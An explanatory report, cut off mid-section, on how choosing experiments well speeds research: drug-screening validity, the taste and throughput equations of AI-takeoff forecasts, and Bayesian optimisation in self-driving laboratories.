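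The most important result is the share of good molecules among those that advance, because the later stages cost the most per molecule. The table shows this share, calculated with Scannell and Bosley's formula, when 1 in 100 of the original molecules is good.

| Molecules tested for each one advanced | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 23% | 35% |
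| 10,000 | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 46% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 57% | 79% |

A company that tests 10,000 molecules using a test with a validity of *r* = 0.5 gets a good one 34% of the time. Improving the test's validity to 0.6 raises this to 52%. With the original test, testing ten times as many molecules raises it to only 46%, and testing 100 times as many raises it to 57%. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in validity had a larger effect than a tenfold change in throughput and could sometimes offset a hundredfold one.

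But at 100 molecules per selection, screening ten times as many molecules helps more than using the better test (23% against 19%), and at 1,000 the two help about equally. The finding that "quality beats quantity" applies to searches that are already large, such as drug screening. With a very poor test, though, even 10,000 times as much screening achieves almost nothing.

Adding more tests is a weak substitute for a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with *r* = 0.9 requires 14 molecules for every good one found. Two tests in a row at 0.7 require 33, and three at 0.6 require 70. A second test can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and is only weakly related to the outcome in patients.

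### A test of the idea in simulated chemistry

The model above contains no chemistry and its molecules are fixed from the start, whereas real chemists improve their molecules round by round. Retchin, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated that process in *DrugGym*. Their program starts from weak candidates, then repeatedly proposes variants, scores them with a predictive model, and simulates making and testing the most promising ones. It stops when a molecule meets targets for potency, solubility and fat-solubility, or when the budget runs out.

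In simulated projects with a budget of 100 molecules, 51% succeeded when the predictive model's typical error was about threefold in potency, but only 1% succeeded when it was a hundredfold. Projects with the less accurate model needed a budget of about 1,600 molecules to come close to the 51% success rate.

Using the model more also helped. With a middling model and a budget of 200 molecules, the success rate rose from 7% to 73% when the model scored 20 molecules for each one made. Making molecules in larger batches cut the number of rounds, and so the time, but increased the total number of molecules needed.

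These effects are large, but the conditions were favorable. The simulated laboratory measured potency with another computer program, the model's errors had no systematic bias, and success meant finding a promising early molecule, which is still many steps from a drug.

### Did predictive validity really fall?

Scannell and Bosley argue that productivity declined because the industry used up its best tests. A laboratory model that predicts well soon yields good drugs, and then there is little reason to keep using it. Research moves to diseases with poor models, and those models stay in use for decades because the diseases remain uncured. Even a small fall in average predictive validity could cancel out enormous gains in throughput.

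*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) supports this with examples. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in live infected animals. They had more success than companies that tested around ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Work on hepatitis C drugs was held back because nobody could reliably grow the virus's genetic material in cells. Once researchers could, they had a usable test, and effective drugs followed.

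A drug-screening test can be good for one disease and poor for related ones. For decades, cancer laboratories screened drugs on fast-growing cancer cells. The drugs they found worked well in childhood leukaemia and other fast-growing cancers, but did much less for most slow-growing ones.

The cases fit the explanation, but none measures how average validity changed. Another weakness of the antibacterial comparison is that the easiest discoveries had yet to be made in the 1930s. Validity is nearly impossible to measure directly because companies almost never give people the molecules that failed in the laboratory, so nobody learns which of those would have worked. Even with such data, telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of molecules. Scannell and colleagues estimate that the same difference in validity, across everything a company does before its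 first human trial, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per molecule entering trials.

The value of a better test also depends on how selective it is. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, modelled a single trial that 39% of drugs pass. Raising the trial's validity from 0.1 to 0.2 made a passing drug 18% more likely to be profitable, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 made one only 1.5% more likely to be. About 2% of the drugs in this example are profitable, so even a perfect trial that passes 39% of them would let through mostly unprofitable ones.

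### Other explanations of the decline

Scannell's earlier work gives four causes, and only the last is mainly about choosing badly. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones. Regulators have demanded more evidence of safety since the thalidomide disaster. Companies got used to solving problems by adding staff and money. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's odds of working in patients.

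These causes act on different parts of the process. New drugs have to improve on old ones, so fewer molecules count as good. Stricter regulation affects execution by making each trial slower and more expensive. Extra staff and money raise the spending per drug even if choice and execution stay the same. A 100-fold fall in drugs per dollar therefore does not show that choices became 100 times worse.

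Another common explanation for the decline in drug discovery is that the easy drugs have all been found. Scannell and Bosley object that this is close to circular, since the main evidence that the remaining drugs are hard to find is the decline itself. They also think the old discoveries were harder than this explanation implies. But they too attribute the decline to something running out, in their case good laboratory models.

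Unreliable published research may also have played a part. *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a review of what goes wrong in drug projects, cites an analysis of 57 projects at one company. In more than two-thirds of them, the company's results disagreed seriously with the published ones. In another analysis, a company could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. A company that picks its targets from such papers chooses badly even if its own tests are good.

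### Does AI pick better drug candidates?

AI can score more molecules and better predict which of them will work in people. Scannell warned Lubroth that many AI drug companies had chosen biological tests because they were easy to automate. An AI system trained on a test that poorly predicts effects in patients will mostly produce wrong answers faster. Scannell was more hopeful about companies that first build a realistic test, often from human data, and then use AI to run it on a larger scale.

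If AI selects better drugs, more of them should succeed in human trials, but a handful of successes or failures are too little evidence to show this. Around 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a comparison would need about 200 AI-selected drugs and 200 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The two groups would also have to be alike. Cancer drugs had the highest failure rate of any major field between 2000 and 2015, so a company that avoided cancer drugs would look good even if its AI added nothing. So would a company that picked targets supported by human genetics, which Scannell and colleagues report are about twice as likely to succeed. Phase I trials, the first and smallest stage, mainly test safety and dosage, so good results there don't show that the drugs work.

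### What trial time does to the gain

Finding a molecule worth developing can take more than 4.5 years, according to Retchin and colleagues. Suppose the remaining safety studies, trials and approval take another eight years, a figure invented for this example. If AI made the first part instant, a successful drug would arrive after eight years instead of 12.5, a speedup of about 1.6 times. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because the steps that AI didn't shorten limit the overall speedup.

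Better choice reduces the number of failed trials. A company needs an average of ten trial programmes for each approved drug if 10% succeed, but five if 20% succeed. If it ran the programmes one after another, doubling the success rate would halve the average wait for an approved drug.

Companies usually run several programmes at once, though, and then most of the gain from better choice is more drugs for patients, or drugs that are cheaper to develop. With ten programmes in parallel, the chance of at least one success is 65% at the lower rate and 89% at the higher one. The first successful drug takes eight years at either rate, because better choice can't bring a drug to patients before its trials are over. At the higher rate, the company could instead run only five programmes and have a 67% chance of at least one success, for about half the money.

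A more predictive test can be slow. When James Black's team developed the first H2 blockers, which reduce stomach acid, in the early 1970s, they tested some of their compounds in live animals. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it measured potency, side effects and how the body handled the drug together. Scannell considers this remarkably informative compared with later methods, which first optimised how tightly a molecule bound to its target and often produced molecules that failed on everything else.

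A recent American programme on depression and anxiety made a similar trade-off. Its researchers used brain scans to check whether a drug changed the response to rewards in about 90 people who had trouble feeling pleasure. The drug did, and at least one company then started a larger trial of it. But collecting comparable scans at many hospitals took so long that Scannell and colleagues describe the programme as slow.

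Long trials also make it slower to learn how to choose experiments. Clio, the electrolyte robot, had each result before it picked the next mixture. A drug company may wait years, sometimes decades, to find out whether a laboratory test pointed to the right molecule, and by then the people who relied on the test may have left. Scannell and colleagues suggest checking a test sooner by trying it on drugs whose effects in people are already known and seeing whether it ranks them correctly. This needs no new trials, but it works only for diseases in which many drugs have already reached patients, and those are often the diseases where better tests are least needed.

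## How do forecasts of AI progress combine choice and execution?

Forecasters of AI progress have to assume how much faster AI research will go if AI gets better at choosing experiments, and how much faster if it only gets better at carrying them out. They have to do this in advance, whereas a drug company can use decades of results to judge whether it chose its molecules well. Several groups have written their assumptions as equations, so readers can trace how they lead to the forecasts. The forecasts depend a good deal on where the equations put research taste, the skill of choosing experiments.

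### Drawing experiments from a pool

*Pseudocode for the model* lists the steps in the *AI 2027* forecasters' simulation of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing all the coding to being superintelligent. In the simulation, ten research teams represent a whole AI company and choose from 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own times for design, programming, running and analysis. It also has its own gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is a reduction in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. All these numbers come from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large.

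A team prepares or analyses one experiment at a time and can have up to three in progress at once. When the team finishes analysing an experiment, the company's algorithms become more efficient and its AI more capable. The better AI shortens the design, programming and analysis of later experiments by amounts the forecasters set by hand. The runs themselves don't get faster, although better monitoring can end them early.

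To pick its next experiment, a team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the best one, so a team with a taste of 1 runs whatever it draws. This is the same best-of-*n* calculation as in drug screening, except that the team knows each experiment's expected gain. A team with more taste considers more options but doesn't judge them any more accurately.

Taste brings diminishing returns. Suppose the experiments' scores are lognormal, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. The best of two draws is then on average 1.5 times as good as a single draw, the best of ten is 3.4 times as good, and the best of 20 is 4.6 times as good. Going from ten draws to 20 doubles the team's taste but improves its experiments by only a third.

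The "best" experiment is the one with the largest gain per week of the team's own work, not counting the time the experiment takes to run. A team with good taste therefore also picks experiments that are quick to prepare and analyse, so some of the benefit of its taste comes from faster execution. According to a note in the pseudocode, the score should ideally include the run time, but simply adding all the times together made things worse.

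The forecasters chose the constants so that a typical run without automation looked roughly realistic. All ten teams have the same taste, though the forecasters planned to vary it. The simulation works out what the forecasters' assumptions imply but does not measure how much taste matters.

### Throughput times taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model*, that treats choice and execution as separate factors. It divides the future into three stages. AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers. Taste here covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

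A reader who had discussed the model with two of its makers summarised the equations in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement on a discussion forum. Throughput, *X*, comes from a CES function of the kind used in the debate over compute bottlenecks:

*X* = [*α*(*C*^0.65)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)(*L*^0.5)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

research effort = *T* × *X*

*C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour, both measured as multiples of a starting level. *α* is the weight on compute, and *T* is the average taste of everyone choosing experiments, whether human or AI. The exponents represent diminishing returns, so ten times as much compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much, and 100 coders working in parallel count as one coder working ten times faster. The median estimate of *ρ* is −0.155, within the range Davidson considered most likely.

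Coding labour has its own bottleneck because the model divides coding into many tasks and combines them with a second CES function. In this function *ρ* is −2, so plenty of labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in unlimited amounts and all the human coders move to the remaining 10%. Coding labour then rises about 32-fold, but because so much of it is in parallel, this is equivalent to a 5.6-fold increase in speed. With equal weights on compute and labour, throughput rises only 2.2-fold.

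The model again uses a lognormal distribution for human taste. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the second makes 3.7 times as much progress as the first from the same experimental throughput. AI taste rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI replaces any human researchers whose taste is worse than its own.

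The timeline model for *AI 2027* counted only labour as an input to software progress. The new model moved the central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of the delay to including experiment compute. Another two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research.

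The numbers in this section come from the December 2025 version of the model, and the forecasters have since revised their work. In January 2026 the model's website began showing results with Kokotajlo's parameter values instead of Lifland's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) covers this change. In August 2026 AI Futures Project added more methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

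### A hundred times more coders

Suppose a company's coding workforce grows 100-fold while its experiment compute stays the same. The exponent of 0.5 turns this into ten times the serial labour, meaning labour that moves work forward step by step. With equal weights, throughput becomes

*X* = [0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.155)]^(1/−0.155) ≈ 2.9

If *ρ* were −1, as in Amdahl's law, throughput would rise only 1.8 times. The table compares this with other changes, again with equal weights.

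| Change | Research effort at *ρ* = −0.155 | Research effort at *ρ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the experiment compute | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times the coding labour | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited coding labour | 87 times | 2 times |
| Twice the taste | 2 times | 2 times |
| 100 times the coding labour and twice the taste | 5.7 times | 3.6 times |

Doubling taste is worth more than a 100-fold coding workforce when *ρ* is −1, and about two-thirds as much when *ρ* is −0.155.

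The equal weights are only for illustration, and other weights change the value of coding labour a good deal. The forecasters' own 90% range for how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace. If the limit were 20 times, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the 100-fold workforce would raise throughput 2.1 times. At a limit of 2 it would raise throughput by only about 20%. (Both figures keep *ρ* at −0.155.)

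In Kokotajlo's version of the model, AI provides ten times the serial coding labour in May 2030, when its research taste equals that of the median researcher at an AI company. Replacing every researcher below the median with this AI would raise the company's average taste by only 12%, from 1.09 to 1.23. An AI that matched the best researcher in 1,000 would multiply the average by 3.4. Under these assumptions, nearly all the early gain comes from execution, and AI's choice of experiments becomes important only once it is better than most researchers'.

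### Why compute doesn't limit taste

Doubling taste doubles research effort in every case because taste multiplies the output of the CES function. Each experiment is worth twice as much, whatever throughput the company has. Taste has the same effect as the factor *c* did when better choice reduced the number of rounds in a project.

Other models treat all thinking as labour and put it inside the function. If taste multiplied the serial coding labour instead, doubling taste would raise research effort by only 40% at *ρ* = −0.155 and 33% at *ρ* = −1. After a 100-fold increase in the coding workforce, the gain at *ρ* = −1 would shrink to 5%, because compute would already be the limit. The claim that taste can get around a shortage of compute is therefore an assumption of the AI Futures Model, and running the model can't confirm it.

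The assumption is reasonable where an informative experiment uses no more compute than a useless one. It fits less well where ideas have to be tested at nearly full size, because researchers who know which experiment would settle a question still need enough compute to run it.

A commenter under the announcement raised a different problem, which is that taste goes out of date. The commenter described taste as a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from their own or other people's experiments. As research moves into new territory, the old rules apply less well and researchers have to learn new ones, and how fast they can learn them depends on throughput. On this view, a laboratory that runs few experiments can't keep its taste good for long. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give AI a head start, but it wouldn't replace new results.

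The model includes this only indirectly. More throughput makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so improves AI taste. But in the model, AI taste never gets worse when research moves to new questions, and an AI doesn't acquire taste from the particular experiments it has seen. If the commenter is right, taste and throughput don't change independently, and multiplying them overstates how much taste can improve without more throughput.

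The reader who summarised the equations also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' tastes. The best few people often set the direction for everyone else, so they should count for more than their share of the headcount. One of the model's makers agreed that the average could be replaced and said they had run out of time to do it. A faithful version would need a separate compute budget for each person and AI system. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI choose better together than either does alone.

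If a company already follows the choices of its best researchers, as this criticism suggests, its current taste is much closer to 3.7 than to 1.09. An AI with the taste of a median researcher would then add almost nothing, and even one that matched the best would add far less than the 3.4-fold gain above.

A third doubt was about AI taste far beyond the human range. The model extends the human pattern, in which each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would then have ideas roughly 50 times as good, and the commenter had no idea whether that was possible. The reply was that the model caps taste, so growth eventually falls below the exponential. Within the human range, the makers relied on a survey with 12 respondents. It found that taste rose about as much per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and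 the top as between the median and the top, which is consistent with an exponential. They advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". The responses were also guesses about human researchers, so they are little help in judging an AI far better than any human.

It may also be hard to say which improvements count as taste. A very capable AI might find ways to run the same experiment on less compute, or waste less effort when many copies work in parallel. The commenter wasn't sure whether this would differ in practice from having better taste. The makers accepted that the penalty for parallel work should ideally differ between AI and people.

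### When better taste would be enough

The forecasters use the model to ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement through taste alone, with no extra compute or coding labour. They call this a taste-only singularity. Better software improves AI's taste, which speeds up research, but each further improvement in software is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

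Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI ability the company gets from a given amount of training compute. The model makes it grow according to

growth of *S* per year = *S*^(1−*β*) × research effort

The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *S*^(−*β*) × research effort. If throughput and training compute stay fixed, research effort changes only with taste. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, so that taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. Then

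growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m*−*β*)

If *m* is larger than *β*, growth speeds up as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *m* is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of research effort takes

2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the previous doubling. With the median values in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so in the median case there is no taste-only singularity. The model for *AI 2027* had implied a ratio of about 0.7. At that ratio, ten doublings take only 3.2 times as long as the first one, whereas at 1.2 they take about 27 times as long.

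In the median case, though, *m* is 0.248 and would have to be only 27% higher to reach the threshold, where it equals *β*. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

Nobody had measured *m* for research taste, so the forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other measures. At the median value, effective compute has to grow about 16-fold for taste to double, and about 200-fold for AI to go from the taste of a median researcher to that of the best in 1,000. The forecast time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to this estimate. Tests such as TasteVal have since made it possible to measure research taste more directly.

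The model can produce a fast takeoff without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep buying compute and better coding still helps a little. In the median simulation with Lifland's parameters, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about five years. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own median estimates were shorter, at 2 and 1.5 years respectively. Lifland expected a shorter step partly because AI might speed up chip production and companies with vast amounts of labour might move to research that needs less compute, neither of which the model includes.

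Even the simulations that reach a singularity may overstate the speed of progress, because their equations assume that AI taste improves as soon as software does. In practice, a company has to train a new model, or at least update an old one, before better algorithms can improve its AI's taste. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, examines this delay, which it calls the generation time. Growth towards infinity in a finite time is possible only if the generation time quickly shrinks towards zero. Better choice of experiments may reduce the number of runs a generation needs, but some training, which is part of execution, still has to happen. Kokotajlo also wanted to look further into limits on how fast one step can follow another, since the model assumes that experiment compute is the bottleneck.

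### A model without a separate term for taste

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question but leave taste out of the equations. They call growth in AI ability self-sustaining if it accelerates without any additional human labour or compute. For this to happen, the effects around the feedback loop have to multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

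Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been growing about threefold a year. They set the effect of algorithms on ability at 6.5. They measure ability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many AI tests, so a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

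The calculation still needs an estimate of how much research effort each point adds. In the past, research effort had to triple for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling every year. The process can sustain itself if the 7 points from one tripling of efficiency are enough to triple research effort again, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported, in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have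 required a nearly 12-fold gain.

The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit and because labour is only one input to research. Even if AI made every coder four times as fast, throughput would rise 1.9 times under the AI Futures Model's formula with equal weights and no change in taste, or about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year when all parts of AI development are counted. If research inputs still tripled each year, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six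 months.

Two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the effect per point to grow as AI gets more useful for research, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect.

The condition for a taste-only singularity has the same form as this one, since *m* > *β* is equivalent to *m*/*β* > 1. The two sets of estimates can therefore be compared.

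| | AI Futures Model, taste only | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 3.2 | 1 |
| Effect of algorithmic efficiency on research effort | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Both loops are below 1, for different reasons. In the AI Futures Model, taste responds weakly to better algorithms, while the return to extra research effort is high. Cunningham and colleagues assume a much lower return, but their figure for the effect on research effort is more than twice as large.

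Part of this gap comes from how each group measures research effort. If a company has ten times as much compute and ten times as many coders, Cunningham and colleagues count ten times the effort. In the AI Futures Model, with equal weights, effort rises less than fourfold because each input has diminishing returns. The same past progress is then explained by a smaller increase in effort, so each unit of effort looks more productive. Combining the high return from one model with the strong effect from the other would give a loop strength of 1.8 and an apparent explosion, but the result would be meaningless because the two models measure effort differently.

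Forecasts that leave out taste can still assess whether AI progress can sustain itself, because this requires only a measure of AI's total effect on research, not how much comes from choosing experiments and how much from carrying them out. But an average from one period may not hold in the next. The fourfold gain comes from a time when AI mostly helped engineers. If coding then stops being the bottleneck, each further improvement in coding will add less, whereas AI could add more if it begins to choose better experiments than people do. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck, and they list modelling taste as future work.

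### Running out of easy improvements

Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI can improve only some algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process ends up needing no compute, total efficiency only doubles. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to training compute instead of research time. Progress may accelerate while AI improves the process it is good at, then stall until it can also improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

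Forecasters expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little time and compute, for example in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. When a test takes seconds, an AI system can make up for poor choices by trying thousands of changes and keeping those that work. Testing a new design may require a large training run, so choosing which designs to try matters much more.

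AI systems working alone on an algorithm may make quick gains at first and then find less and less to improve. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty developed this worry about diminishing returns into an apple-picking model of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the model as evidence against a lasting acceleration.

An early burst of progress can mislead forecasters. Suppose a training program has 40 possible improvements worth 2% each, and today's AI can find 30 of them. Together, those 30 would make the program about 1.8 times as efficient. If the AI finds them all in a month, anyone who extends the trend will expect more than a 1,000-fold gain within a year. But running more copies of the AI would only make it run out of improvements sooner. Further progress requires an AI or a person that can find the other ten or think of a different kind of program.

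The AI Futures Model uses *β* to represent ideas getting harder to find, smoothly and for all kinds of research at once. If the easy improvements run out abruptly in some areas, a forecast using a constant *β* estimated from past human research could overestimate progress by AI systems that are good at optimising code but poor at choosing new directions. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might accelerate on measurable tasks while remaining weak at "vision" or "taste". They add that such a system could still stumble on something with wider uses, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, while only trying to improve a test score.

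## How many experiments do automated laboratories save by choosing better?

Forecasters of AI progress have to guess how much choosing better experiments speeds up research, because nobody can rerun a year of AI research with different researchers. But a self-driving laboratory can test a different planning program by repeating a search, or by simulating the search with existing results. Dozens of laboratories have done this, and nearly all the planning programs they tested use Bayesian optimisation.

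### Bayesian optimisation with one variable

Suppose a chemist wants to know which of 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 °C gives the highest yield. She has tried 60 °C, which gave a 40% yield, and 100 °C, which gave 60%.

The planner first fits a model to these two results. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. For every untested temperature it gives a prediction and an uncertainty, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the tested temperatures. (In this example the model starts out expecting yields of 50%, give or take 20 points. It assumes a correlation of 0.61 between yields 20 degrees apart and 0.14 between yields 40 degrees apart.)

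The planner then has to weigh the prediction against the uncertainty. The rule for doing this is called an acquisition function, and one of the simplest is

score = prediction + *λ* × uncertainty

where *λ* sets how much the planner values exploring. With *λ* = 1 the scores are:

| Temperature | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 43% | 16 | 59 |
| 80 °C | 50% | 12 | 62 |
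| 120 °C | 57% | 16 | 73 |

The planner picks 120 °C. The chemist runs the reaction and gets only 40%. The planner refits the model with this third result, and 80 °C now scores highest, at 66, against 58 for 40 °C. She tries 80 °C and gets 72%. After another refit, 40 °C scores 46, far below the 72% she already has, so the search ends.

With *λ* = 0, she would have stopped at 100 °C, because none of the first three predictions was higher than the 60% she already had. Another common rule, expected improvement, scores an experiment by the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting failures as zero.

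The planner saved one experiment out of five here, which hardly justifies using it, but real searches are much larger. A typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, according to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), and researchers can explore less than 0.1% of the possibilities. Ten variables with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations.

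### Two ways to score a planner

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

*AF* = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the planner needs

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments, *n*:

*EF* = planner's best result after *n* / reference method's best result after *n*

If a planner reaches a yield of 80% in 20 experiments and random choice takes 120, the acceleration factor is 6. If random choice has reached only 64% after 20 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 1.25.

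The acceleration factor depends on the target. Random choice needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a condition in the top 1%, and 693 for one in the top 0.1%. If a planner needs 20 experiments to reach the top 1% and 60 to reach the top 0.1%, its acceleration factor is about 3.5 or 12, depending on which target its makers report.

The enhancement factor can never exceed the best possible result divided by the median one, so a planner can't score well on a material whose properties barely vary. In simulations, Adesiji and colleagues found that making the best result stand out more from the median raised the enhancement factor but left the acceleration factor much the same. Changing the units can also change the enhancement factor. A melting point of 40 °C is twice one of 20 °C, but in kelvins the ratio is 1.07.

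### Where the median of six comes from

Adesiji and colleagues searched a database of publications for self-driving laboratories and found 111 studies. Only about 40% of these had tried to measure the planner's performance. The final collection has 42 studies with 63 comparisons, from which the review lists 33 acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6.

The review summarizes this as reaching top results six times faster than random sampling. But the list also includes comparisons with other baselines, and grouping the comparisons by baseline gives quite different medians.

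| Reference | Acceleration factors listed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 |
| A grid or similar evenly spread design | 6 | 35 |
| Another planning program | 6 | 6.5 |
| Human choice | 2 | 1.3 |

Evenly spread experiments do badly partly because a laboratory has to decide how many to run in advance and then run them all. In one project, a robot searched for the toughest 3D-printed structure, and the comparison was a grid of 600 structures, each tested three times. The robot's planner matched the grid's best result with 18 times fewer experiments. The review also lists a factor of 56 for the same project, using the planner's own best result as the target.

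The second-highest factor from physical experiments, listed as 37.5, is harder to accept. A laboratory called Smart Dope made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, and tried to maximise the number of photons they emit for every 100 they absorb. An evenly spread set of 150 experiments reached 151 photons, and the planner reached 158 after four more. The factor is 150 divided by 4. But the planner was trained on those 150 experiments, so a laboratory starting from nothing could not have skipped them.

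The factor of 100 comes from a search for palladium films that conduct well and need little heat to make. The planner found as good a range of trade-offs in 100 simulated steps as random sampling did in 10,000. This shows how slowly random sampling improves near the end of a search, but no laboratory would have made 10,000 random films.

Only seven of the 33 factors come from laboratories that ran both methods as new physical experiments. Most come from replays, in which the planner picks from a table of past results. Replays need no new experiments, so a team can repeat them hundreds of times to reduce the effect of luck, but the planner can pick only conditions that somebody has already tested. Adesiji and colleagues also note that physical comparisons often leave out the experiments needed to set the range of each variable and get the laboratory working. Most of the 111 studies reported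 no comparison, so the median could be too high if teams whose planners performed well were more likely to report one.

### More variables, more to gain

In the review, acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables. This makes sense because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations, and a planner can learn that most of them are not worth trying.

The listed factors support this mainly for searches with few variables. Their median rises from 2.5 for one to three variables to 10 for four, but is about 7 for five or more. The searches also differ in their targets and references, so the number of variables may not be the only cause of these differences.

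Enhancement factors rise at first, peak at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then fall. In a search with four variables, the planner's lead over random choice would therefore be largest after 40 to 80 experiments. Random choice later catches up because the order of experiments matters less once a laboratory has tried much of the space. Peak factors are between 1 and 2 when studies compare values of the measured property itself. Some studies instead compare how many top candidates each method has found, and the highest factor among these is 23.

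When Adesiji and colleagues made the simulated search harder by narrowing the peak around the best conditions, the planner needed more experiments, but its maximum advantage over random choice grew. Measurement noise also slowed the search, especially when the peak was narrow. A less noisy instrument can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed without any change to the planner.

### The same method with different models

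Two laboratories that both use Bayesian optimisation can save very different numbers of experiments, because the planner's choices depend on the model it fits. Researchers compared several models by replaying five sets of materials data, each with three to five variables. The sets covered polymer and carbon-nanotube mixtures, silver nanoparticles, perovskites (a class of solar-cell material), and two kinds of 3D printing.

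The largest set held the 600 printed structures from the toughness search. Each planner started from two random results and ran until it had found 80% of the toughest 5%. Random choice needed about 480 tests. A Gaussian process that treated all variables alike needed about 170, but one that learned how strongly each variable mattered needed about 75. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, needed about 85. So the two better models cut the number of tests about sixfold compared with random choice, and the simpler Gaussian process cut it less than threefold.

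Adesiji and colleagues list factors of 2, 4 and 8 for different planners on these structures, which again shows how widely the factor can vary on a single dataset.

The two good planners chose quite different experiments. Of all the structures that either had tested by the time they reached the target, only about 30% had been tested by both. Evidently no single order was right, and a planner can save a lot of work without finding the perfect next experiment.

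The gains were smaller on the other four datasets. After the same number of experiments, the planners found at most two to four times as many top candidates as random choice, compared with up to eight times for the printed structures. But Bayesian optimisation had already guided much of the data collection for those four datasets, so they contained few very poor conditions. A random pick from them is therefore fairly good, and the replay understates what the planners would save in a new search.

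### Choosing yeast experiments by price

Some experiments cost far more than others, so running fewer of them doesn't always save money. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that took prices into account. The system worked out what certain yeast genes do by growing strains that each lacked one gene. If a strain can't grow on a basic medium but recovers when a particular nutrient is added, the missing gene probably helps make that nutrient.

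King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, describe how the system picked its experiments. It gave each possible function of a gene a probability, and then chose the experiment with the lowest expected total cost. In simplified form,

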